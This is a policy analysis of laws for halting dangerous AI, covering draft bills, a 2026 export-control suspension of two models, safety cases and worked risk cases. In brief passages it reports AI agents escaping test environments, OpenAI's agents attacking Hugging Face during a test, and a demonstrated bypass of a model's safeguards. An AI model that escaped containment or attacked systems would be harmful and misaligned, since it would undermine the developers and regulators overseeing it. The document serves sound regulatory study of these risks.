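A narrow trigger protects developers from officials who might use the power carelessly or to pressure a company. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* points out that none of the recent incidents with AI agents caused harm on the scale in Anthropic's draft. Under that draft, a court would have to infer from those incidents the danger of a much larger disaster before it could act.

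### Reporting duties

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers and creates a civil penalty (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), but it does not give officials the power to stop a deployment.

Most reports concern events that have already happened, so nobody has to forecast their likelihood, but officials still have to decide how serious an event must be to require a report. Jefferson Public Radio says that SB 53 sets a high threshold, and Newsom asked for ways to extend the reporting duty to incidents in which developers lose control of a model, such as the recent hackings. His panel would also cut the time for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours.

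FRONTIER would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. In Europe, the Commission interprets the AI Act's reporting duty as covering cybersecurity breaches, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither the Commission's guidelines nor the related code of practice binds AI companies or courts.

These near misses help regulators judge a worst case because a record without catastrophes is weak evidence. If AI agents leave their test environments 50 times without doing harm, a regulator learns how often one of the conditions for a disaster is already being met.

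| Legal form | Text | What triggers it | Probability in the trigger? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | EU AI Act, Article 5 | A listed practice | Only in some entries | In force |
| Ban | UK superintelligence bill | Ability to cause serious damage to national security | Not in the definition, but part of the recklessness test | Introduced in September 2026 without government support |
| Ban, with a pause until a regulator exists | Sanders and Casar's bill | Broad human-level ability, or ability to disempower humanity | No | Announced in September 2026 |
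| Ban on unreasonable risk | California's SB 1047 | Unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Emergency order | FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, without a number | In House committees in September 2026 |
| Court order | Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Yes, without a number | Shown to lawmakers in October 2026 |
| Emergency shutdown | California panel's report | A dangerous system that its developer won't contain | Left for legislators to settle | Recommended in November 2026 |
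| Reporting duty | California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | No, if the event has already happened | In force |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped two AI models without any of these bills. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

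The order's legal basis was export control. American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, called a "deemed export", even if that person is in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

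The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". Customers began to get access back on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

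Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company also said that no tester had found a way to bypass the safeguards broadly, but that somebody probably would one day. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders had little to check its account against because, according to the company, the order gave no specific details.

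A strict worst-case assessment would give more weight to the prediction that somebody will defeat the safeguards than to the demonstration. An assessor who accepted the prediction would have to treat Fable's worst case as the same as Mythos's. The assessor would also need to know how much harm either model could do beyond what other models already allowed. The demonstration of a few minor flaws can't show this, because Mythos without its safeguards could do far more.

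The episode shows that the US government can stop a hosted model within hours, without a law written for AI, if the developer obeys. It also shows that export control fits a worst-case rule poorly, because the order depended on who was using the models. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, an electricity company with an entirely American staff could have kept using the models to control a power grid.

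Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process. It made the same request in a policy framework covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its October draft would bar federal agencies from suspending a model on their own authority. РБК-Украина's *Смерть 50 человек или миллиард убытков* links that clause to the June order, drawing on reporting by Politico.

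FRONTIER would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would know which procedure to expect, but if the Secretary were slow or reluctant to act, no other official could step in on that ground. An official could still try to restrict the model on a different ground, such as the spread of sensitive technology to foreigners, and a court would have to decide whether the exclusive procedure applied.

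Courts can correct officials, but they may take months. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that a federal court ruled on 27 August that the defence department had acted unlawfully when it labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A wrongful suspension can do much of its damage before a court rules, which is a good reason to require a quick hearing and an expiry date.

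### How a restriction ends

A developer that wants a restriction lifted needs a way to show that the system is safe enough. Nuclear and offshore oil operators use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. For the grid controller, it might work like this:

1. **Make a precise claim.** The company claims that no failure of the controller can cut power to more than one district for longer than six hours in winter.
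2. **Divide the claim into parts that people can check.** The controller has no connection to switches in other districts, a faulty update can't reach two districts at once, and crews can restore power by hand within six hours.
3. **Attach evidence to each part.** This might include a wiring inspection, records of past updates and the results of surprise drills.
4. **Let outsiders attack the argument.** A reviewer may discover that technicians use the same laptop in two districts, which connects systems that were supposed to be separate.
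5. **State when the case expires.** A new model, additional switches or cuts to the repair crew would require a new case.

The company is arguing here that the worst outcome has become less severe. But the reviewer still has to judge how likely the wiring is to stay separate and the crews are to arrive. Strict rules about which safeguards count can narrow that judgement.

A model's developer usually has a harder task. Reducing a general-purpose model's capabilities would make it less useful, so the developer's safety case has to show that safeguards will stop people from misusing them. That case depends on how often the safeguards fail, so whether the restriction ends depends on the probability of misuse, even if that probability played no part in the decision to impose it.

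Estimates of that kind are easy to get wrong. Suppose two safeguards protect the grid: software that rejects dangerous commands, and an operator who can veto them. Each misses one dangerous command in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss one in 10,000. But if a tenth of the software's failures come from a false sensor reading, and the operator relies on the same sensor, both miss about one in 900.

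The argument as a whole can also be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in a million, but reviewers think there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake. If it does, they think the true figure would be one in 1,000. Their overall estimate should be about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible mistake. Adding safeguards to the model would barely change that total unless they also made the mistake less likely or less serious.

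A restriction can also end because the rest of the world has changed. FRONTIER doesn't count the risk from information that people can already find in a substantially similar form outside AI models. If someone published dangerous laboratory instructions in a journal, a developer could reasonably argue that its model no longer added to the danger, even though the developer had done nothing to make the model safer.

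How long a restriction lasts depends heavily on who has to justify it. A final order under FRONTIER lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, so the developer benefits from uncertainty. The order must also state what would end it, so the developer at least knows what to prove. ControlAI's draft lets a minister give emergency directions for up to six months and renew them after a review, but its ban on superintelligence has no expiry date. After a conviction, the court would normally have to order the destruction of the model's weights.

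The draft does require the government to justify some of its restrictions. Before prescribing precautions for developers, the minister would have to publish an explanation of what dangers they address, how each would help, and why they restrict no more than necessary. The minister would review the explanation at least every six months. It resembles a safety case written by the regulator, and legislators could require one for any long-lasting restriction.

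Orders that lapse by default suit hosted models, because a regulator can suspend a hosted model again. But a developer could publish open weights as soon as an order expired, and the regulator could not undo that. A restriction on releasing open weights should therefore continue until the developer has shown why it should end.

### Developers abroad, private use and rivals

A country's ban may not apply to the developers its drafters worry about most. Under ControlAI's draft, there is an offence only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work happens in the United Kingdom. A company that trained a model in Texas and ran it there for British customers could argue that it had committed no offence.

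A government can restrict how AI is used at home more easily than it can oversee a developer abroad. A British minister can't inspect a laboratory in Texas, but can forbid an electricity company in Yorkshire from connecting its switches to that laboratory's model. Like any limit on function, this restriction would not deal with outside attackers.

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model also do not cover its use inside the company. FRONTIER defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly to develop or test the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule limited to deployment under that definition would not have applied. FRONTIER's reporting duties and emergency orders therefore also cover internal use.

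To enforce such rules, officials have to find out what companies are doing in private. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a model on the company's premises. It would also forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the results, except where inspectors needed its technical help. This ban would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass the next inspection. Newsom's panel recommends making companies disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

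Voluntary restrictions are especially vulnerable to rivals who don't stop. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed its pledge to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

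These two decisions are consistent. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival, and the dangerous model may appear anyway. Anthropic's change is therefore evidence that competition can weaken a voluntary promise, even at a company that had made safety part of its public identity. It is weaker evidence against legal restrictions, because a law can bind every developer in the country. Competition from foreign rivals would remain, and supporters of legal limits mainly propose to address it with controls on computing hardware, treaties, and liability.

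### Hardware, treaties and liability

Large training runs need many specialised chips, which are easier to find than a file of weights. ControlAI's draft would require selected suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers, including how much each one used and, if known, for what purpose. Any supplier would have to report a customer it suspected of using its equipment for a banned project. Officials could then look for unusually large customers instead of searching every software company.

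Limits based on computing also need regular tightening, which FRONTIER doesn't provide for. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the official in charge could raise that figure by regulation but not lower it. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes just over 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with an eighth of that, and the law would not cover the new model.

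Sanders has also proposed a blunter measure in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The halt would be fairly simple to enforce because inspectors can see a building site. But it would restrict harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones, and companies could keep using the data centres they already had.

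A treaty could extend limits to developers abroad. ControlAI's draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. Sanders and Casar would combine international agreements with export controls. Any such treaty would need reliable inspections, because a country that expected its rivals to cheat would have a strong reason to cheat first.

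Governments have been slow to negotiate an international agreement on AI limits. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, asking governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. When Sobel argued for his bill, he looked to Britain to take up AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027 and warned against delaying international talks. A drafter at the end of 2026 therefore can't assume such limits will be in place, and should write a national rule that does some good without them.

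Courts can hold a foreign developer liable if it has customers or property in the country. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to contain their tests. But courts award damages after the harm is done, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes. FRONTIER therefore adds fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order, even if no disaster follows.

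Some drafters would also make individuals liable for violations. PolicyRisk reports that people who wilfully broke an emergency order under FRONTIER could face up to ten years in prison, and ControlAI's draft allows life sentences for offences involving superintelligence. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, but the threat of prison may also lead an engineer who discovers an alarming ability by accident to hide it. ControlAI's draft tries to prevent this with a self-reporting scheme that would let people who took the required precautions tell the authorities about an accident without fear of prosecution.

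## Applying the rule to four AI deployments

Officials can test a draft rule by applying it to particular deployments and comparing the results with those of a risk-based rule. The four cases here are an AI controller at a chlorine plant, a hosted model that is very good at hacking, a model with published weights that might help people make biological weapons, and AI authority over nuclear launch. For each case, an official answers five questions:

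1. Does the worst case pass the severity threshold?
2. What does the AI system add to the harm that could happen without it?
3. Does anything cap the harm?
4. What would a consequence-based rule decide?
5. What would a risk-based rule decide?

The cases share these assumptions:

- The severity threshold is 1,000 deaths from one accident or attack, as in the grid example.
- The consequence-based rule refuses a deployment if the worst credible case that it could cause or enable reaches the threshold. A cap counts only if it is physical or has recently passed a test.
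- The risk-based rule picks the option with the fewest expected deaths, after subtracting any lives the deployment saves. It ignores money and injuries.
- The chlorine distances and the results of the biology trial are real. The populations, probabilities and death tolls in the calculations are invented.

### An AI controller at a chlorine plant

A water company keeps chlorine in a 90-ton tank at the edge of a city. It wants an AI system to run the valves that feed the gas into its treatment works.

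The official first works out how dangerous the plant is without the AI system. Ninety tons is 180,000 pounds, and the American chemical rule assumes that all of it escapes in ten minutes:

180,000 lb ÷ 10 minutes = 18,000 lb per minute

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes tables that convert a release rate into a distance. The chlorine table in its *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999) has no row for 18,000 pounds a minute. The nearest row, 20,000, gives 14 miles in an urban area and more than 25 miles in open country. EPA also lets operators interpolate between rows, which shortens the urban distance to about 13 miles.

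An operator in open country would report 25 miles. According to EPA's *Minimum and Maximum Distance to Endpoint*, the law sets no maximum, but the agency's calculation tool reports any distance over 25 miles as 25 miles.

EPA calls distances beyond six to ten miles "very uncertain". The distances also mark how far away the gas could still cause serious injury, so most people near the edge of the circle would survive. Suppose the wind carries the gas over only part of the circle and most people there escape or shelter indoors, so that one in 1,000 people inside the circle dies.

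| Site | Radius | People per square mile | People inside | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a city | 14 miles | 2,000 | 1.23 million | About 1,230 |
| Open country | 25 miles | 50 | 98,000 | About 98 |

The city plant exceeds the threshold and the rural one doesn't, although the gas travels further in open country. Real accidents have usually been much less deadly than the worst case. In 2005 a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, released about 60 tons of chlorine and killed nine people.

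The 1,230 deaths reflect the hazard of the plant itself, because a corroded weld could burst the city tank even if no AI system were involved. The controller adds only the hazard from releases that its own commands could cause. Suppose it controls just the feed line, and a narrow opening built into the pipe limits the flow to 500 pounds a minute. EPA's table gives a distance of 2.1 miles for that rate in a built-up area, which means about 28 deaths on the same assumptions. The tank would take six hours to empty at that rate, so the estimate also assumes that the crew can close a valve by hand early on.

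The narrow pipe limits the harm whatever the controller does, so the consequence-based rule allows this deployment. The rule would prohibit a version that also controlled the pumps that fill the tank, because overfilling the tank could burst it.

A risk-based rule might allow that version too. Suppose a human crew would burst the tank by overfilling it once in 100,000 years, and the AI system once in 200,000. Letting the AI system fill the tank would then cut expected deaths from about 12 to six per 1,000 years. The consequence-based rule would still leave the job to the crew, despite the higher expected deaths.

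But nobody has 200,000 years of observations of an AI system filling chlorine tanks. If its true rate were once in 50,000 years, expected deaths would double to about 25 per 1,000 years.

The choice of gas model can also change the consequence-based decision. For a release of another gas, ethylene oxide, EPA's table gave a distance of 3.6 miles and the computer model ALOHA gave 2.2. If the chlorine distance shrank in the same proportion, the city radius would be about 8.6 miles and the worst case about 460 deaths. The rule would then allow the AI system to fill the tank as well. EPA lets operators use other models if they think its tables overstate the danger, so a rule with a severity threshold should specify the gas model.

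Increasing the scale of a deployment can make the consequence-based rule prohibit it, as with the 30 dams. If a supplier updated the same feed-line controller at 40 city plants on one night, a single fault could kill about 1,100 people. The rule would prohibit this shared update, although it allows the controller at each plant. The supplier could solve this by updating a few plants at a time and checking each group before updating the next.

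### A hosted model with severe cyber capability

A developer has a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that hospitals and water companies use. The developer runs the model on its own computers. It can withhold the model, offer it only to vetted defenders, or offer it to everyone. Suppose the worst credible attack would kill 5,000 people, so the case passes the threshold.

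The model helps defenders as well as attackers, as early users of Anthropic's Mythos model found. An official who withholds such a model should count the flaws that would go unfixed without it.

To compare the three options, suppose that:

- the software contains 1,000 dangerous flaws that nobody knows about;
- defenders fix 100 of them in a year without the model, 600 if only vetted defenders have it, and 700 if everyone does;
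- each flaw still open carries a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 5,000 people;
- attackers with the model are four times as likely to exploit each open flaw;
- there is also a one-in-1,000 chance per year that a vetted user misuses the model for such an attack.

| Option | Flaws left open | Chance of a deadly attack per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 900 | 0.9% | 45 |
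| Vetted defenders only | 400 | 0.5% | 25 |
| Everyone | 300 | 1.2% | 60 |

Under the risk-based rule, the model goes to vetted defenders. Withholding it instead would result in 20 more expected deaths a year, because attackers would find flaws that defenders would have fixed.

The worst case is 5,000 deaths in every row, including the first, because attackers have other tools. An official who used maximin to compare the three options would find a tie. The consequence-based rule avoids the tie because it covers only attacks the deployment could enable, but it would then prohibit even vetted access.

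The developer can reduce the worst case of vetted access by letting each defender examine only its own software. A dishonest employee could then steal the flaws in only one supplier's product, which might disable 20 hospitals and kill 400 people. With that limit, the consequence-based rule allows vetted access but still prohibits public access. The limit has to pass a test first, since a defender might upload somebody else's code and claim to own it.

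The developer's power to close an attacker's account would count as a cap only if drills showed that staff could stop an attack before it killed 1,000 people.

Both sets of decisions depend on what attackers already have. If criminals have stolen a copy of the model, they are four times as likely to exploit a flaw under every option. Expected deaths rise to 180 a year if the developer withholds the model and 85 with vetted access, but stay at 60 with public access. The risk-based rule would then favour public access. The consequence-based rule might also allow it, because public access would give those criminals nothing new, though it would still help attackers without a copy.

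Slow repairs shift the risk-based decision the other way, toward withholding the model. If vetted defenders found hundreds of flaws but fixed only 150, expected deaths under vetted access would be about 48 a year, slightly more than if the developer withheld the model. An official who includes the benefit to defenders should therefore count only the flaws they fix.

### Publishing the weights of a model that knows biology

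A contagious pathogen could kill millions of people, so a model that helped someone make one would exceed any threshold in this field. Little would limit the harm after publication, so the decision depends mostly on how much help the model adds.

The best public evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, they worked on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

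The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The participants had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
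| Completed all three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference between the groups on the main outcome was well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). The AI group did better at growing cells, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more completions on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

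The models were often of little use for the hardest parts. They frequently gave wrong genetic sequences when participants asked for help assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is weak evidence about the worst case for several reasons:

- **Few people finished.** The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.
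- **It left out parts of the work.** Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.
- **The participants were beginners.** Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The trial doesn't measure help for trained biologists.
- **The models are old.** Newer ones make fewer mistakes with some biological data, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

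A trial of this size could also miss a rare person whom AI helps a great deal. If AI were decisive for one beginner in 500, a group of 77 would have an 86% chance of including none of them. The trial mainly measured the average effect, but a worst-case assessment is mostly about these rare people.

The consequence-based rule therefore bars the developer from publishing a new, more capable model unless other tests can rule out serious help. The developer could still host the model if it passed the same misuse test applied to the cyber model.

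The risk-based decision depends on which value in the trial's range is correct. Suppose that a successful attack kills a million people and that, as in the earlier example, 20 groups a year each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. That is 200 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that publishing the weights saves 100 lives a year by making medical research cheaper.

| How much AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success | Change in expected deaths from attacks per year | Risk-based decision |
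|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | −52 | Publish |
| 1.42 | +84 | Publish |
| 2.62 | +324 | Refuse |

The break-even multiplier is 1.5, close to the trial's central estimate. But a beginner's success at a typical laboratory task is a poor proxy for an attacker's success at a whole attack, so the table shows how sensitive the decision is and doesn't estimate the real danger.

The decision also depends on what others have already published. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. Both estimates are more than a year old and compare general ability, so the current gap in biology may differ.

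If either estimate held, by the summer of 2026 anyone could download a model about as good as those in the trial. Publishing another model at that level would add little danger, and both rules would allow it. Most of the trial's evidence is therefore about models that nobody can now restrict.

When a model is ahead of everything already published, a short gap before another developer publishes an equal one reduces the stakes under the risk-based rule but doesn't change which option is better. Suppose the multiplier is 2.62 and the gap is three months. Refusing publication then avoids 81 expected deaths instead of 324 and forgoes saving 25 lives instead of 100, so refusal is still better by the same ratio. The three months are worth more if governments use them to improve the screening of DNA orders or to stock protective equipment.

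A short gap is a bigger problem for the consequence-based rule. If the rule binds only one developer, the worst case becomes possible again as soon as another developer publishes, so the rule has to cover every developer who could reach that level.

### AI authority over nuclear launch

A government considers letting an AI system order a nuclear strike without a person's approval. Suppose a mistaken launch and the retaliation would kill 100 million people, 100,000 times the threshold. Nothing would cap the harm after launch.

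The AI system would remove the person who might doubt a false alarm. During the Cold War, early-warning systems wrongly indicated an attack several times, and human judgement prevented a possible catastrophe, according to Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*.

The consequence-based rule prohibits this deployment, and few governments would openly object. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point.

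Congress put a similar principle into law in section 1638 of its defence act for fiscal year 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section's heading, recorded in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, describes it as a "sense of Congress", and the section states a policy without creating an offence.

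Later commitments are broader but vaguer:

- **United Nations, 2025.** The General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France were among those against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).
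- **United States and China, November 2026.** The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have yet to decide what counts as a major action, and haven't explained how anyone would check compliance.
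- **Non-nuclear states, December 2026.** At a UN conference, 75 countries called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control. All nine states that have or are believed to have such weapons boycotted the conference, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

The UN resolution covers the whole command system, and the United States had already accepted the narrower principle about the launch decision. A vote against the resolution therefore doesn't show that a government wants AI to launch missiles.

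A consequence-only rule faces little resistance here because the case satisfies nearly all of Gardiner's conditions for maximin. The outcome is unacceptable, its mechanism is easy to describe, and nobody can calculate its probability. Governments give up little because a person can make the decision instead, and no company loses a product or patient a treatment. Only a few governments have to comply, whereas millions of people might download a biology model.

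According to Fakti's *Armageddon on Autopilot*, the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own version of the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. In their view, an enemy that expects no retaliation may attack, so refusing automation could also end in nuclear war. If an official accepts that, both options have a similar worst case and maximin no longer favours refusal. But even the Soviet system could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, so a government can plan for the death of its leaders without giving the decision to a machine.

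Automation could also make threats more effective. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss an experiment they ran with more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version people controlled the strike, and in another an automated system did. Fakti reports that the automated threat made members of the public over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament about 9% more likely to support backing down. Most participants didn't change their position, but a government that wants to frighten its rivals still has a reason to automate control of its nuclear weapons or pretend it has done so.

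The risk-based rule can't give a reliable answer. Suppose the AI system has a one-in-a-million chance per year of launching by mistake, which means 100 expected deaths a year. If the system also lowers the yearly chance of an enemy attack by one in 100,000, it prevents 1,000 expected deaths a year, so the rule allows it. Neither probability is testable. To support the one-in-a-million claim from experience with 95% confidence, nine countries that each ran one such system would need more than 300,000 years without a mistaken launch.

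The restriction meets resistance again if it covers AI systems that only warn or advise. A strict consequence-based rule would cover them, because a false warning could lead a president to order the same catastrophic strike, particularly with only minutes to decide. Governments have not agreed to such a broad restriction. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the American policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

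The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI is already entering these systems without the necessary safeguards, and calls for fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country. A drafter could require that a warning from an AI system never be the only evidence for a launch, and that officers practise rejecting false warnings in surprise drills. These measures would make a mistaken launch less likely but would not change the worst case.

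### Comparing the decisions

| | Chlorine controller | Hosted cyber model | Published biology model | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the worst case pass 1,000 deaths?** | Yes for the city tank (1,230), no for the feed line (28) | Yes (5,000) | Yes (possibly millions) | Yes (100 million) |
| **What does the AI system add?** | Another way to release the gas | Faster discovery of flaws by attackers and defenders | An uncertain amount of help for attackers | The loss of a person who could doubt a false alarm |
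| **Does anything cap the harm?** | A narrow pipe | A tested limit to each defender's own software | Very little after publication | Nothing after launch |
| **Consequence-based decision** | Allow control of the feed line, refuse control of filling | Refuse public access, allow vetted defenders with the limit | Refuse publication if tests can't rule out serious help | Refuse |
| **Risk-based decision** | Allow both if the AI system makes fewer mistakes than the crew | Allow vetted defenders only | Publish if the multiplier is below 1.5 | No reliable answer |
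| **A change that alters a decision** | A gas model with shorter distances lets the consequence-based rule allow filling | A stolen copy makes public access the risk-based choice | Equally capable published models lead both rules to allow publication | An equally bad worst case without automation removes maximin's reason to refuse |
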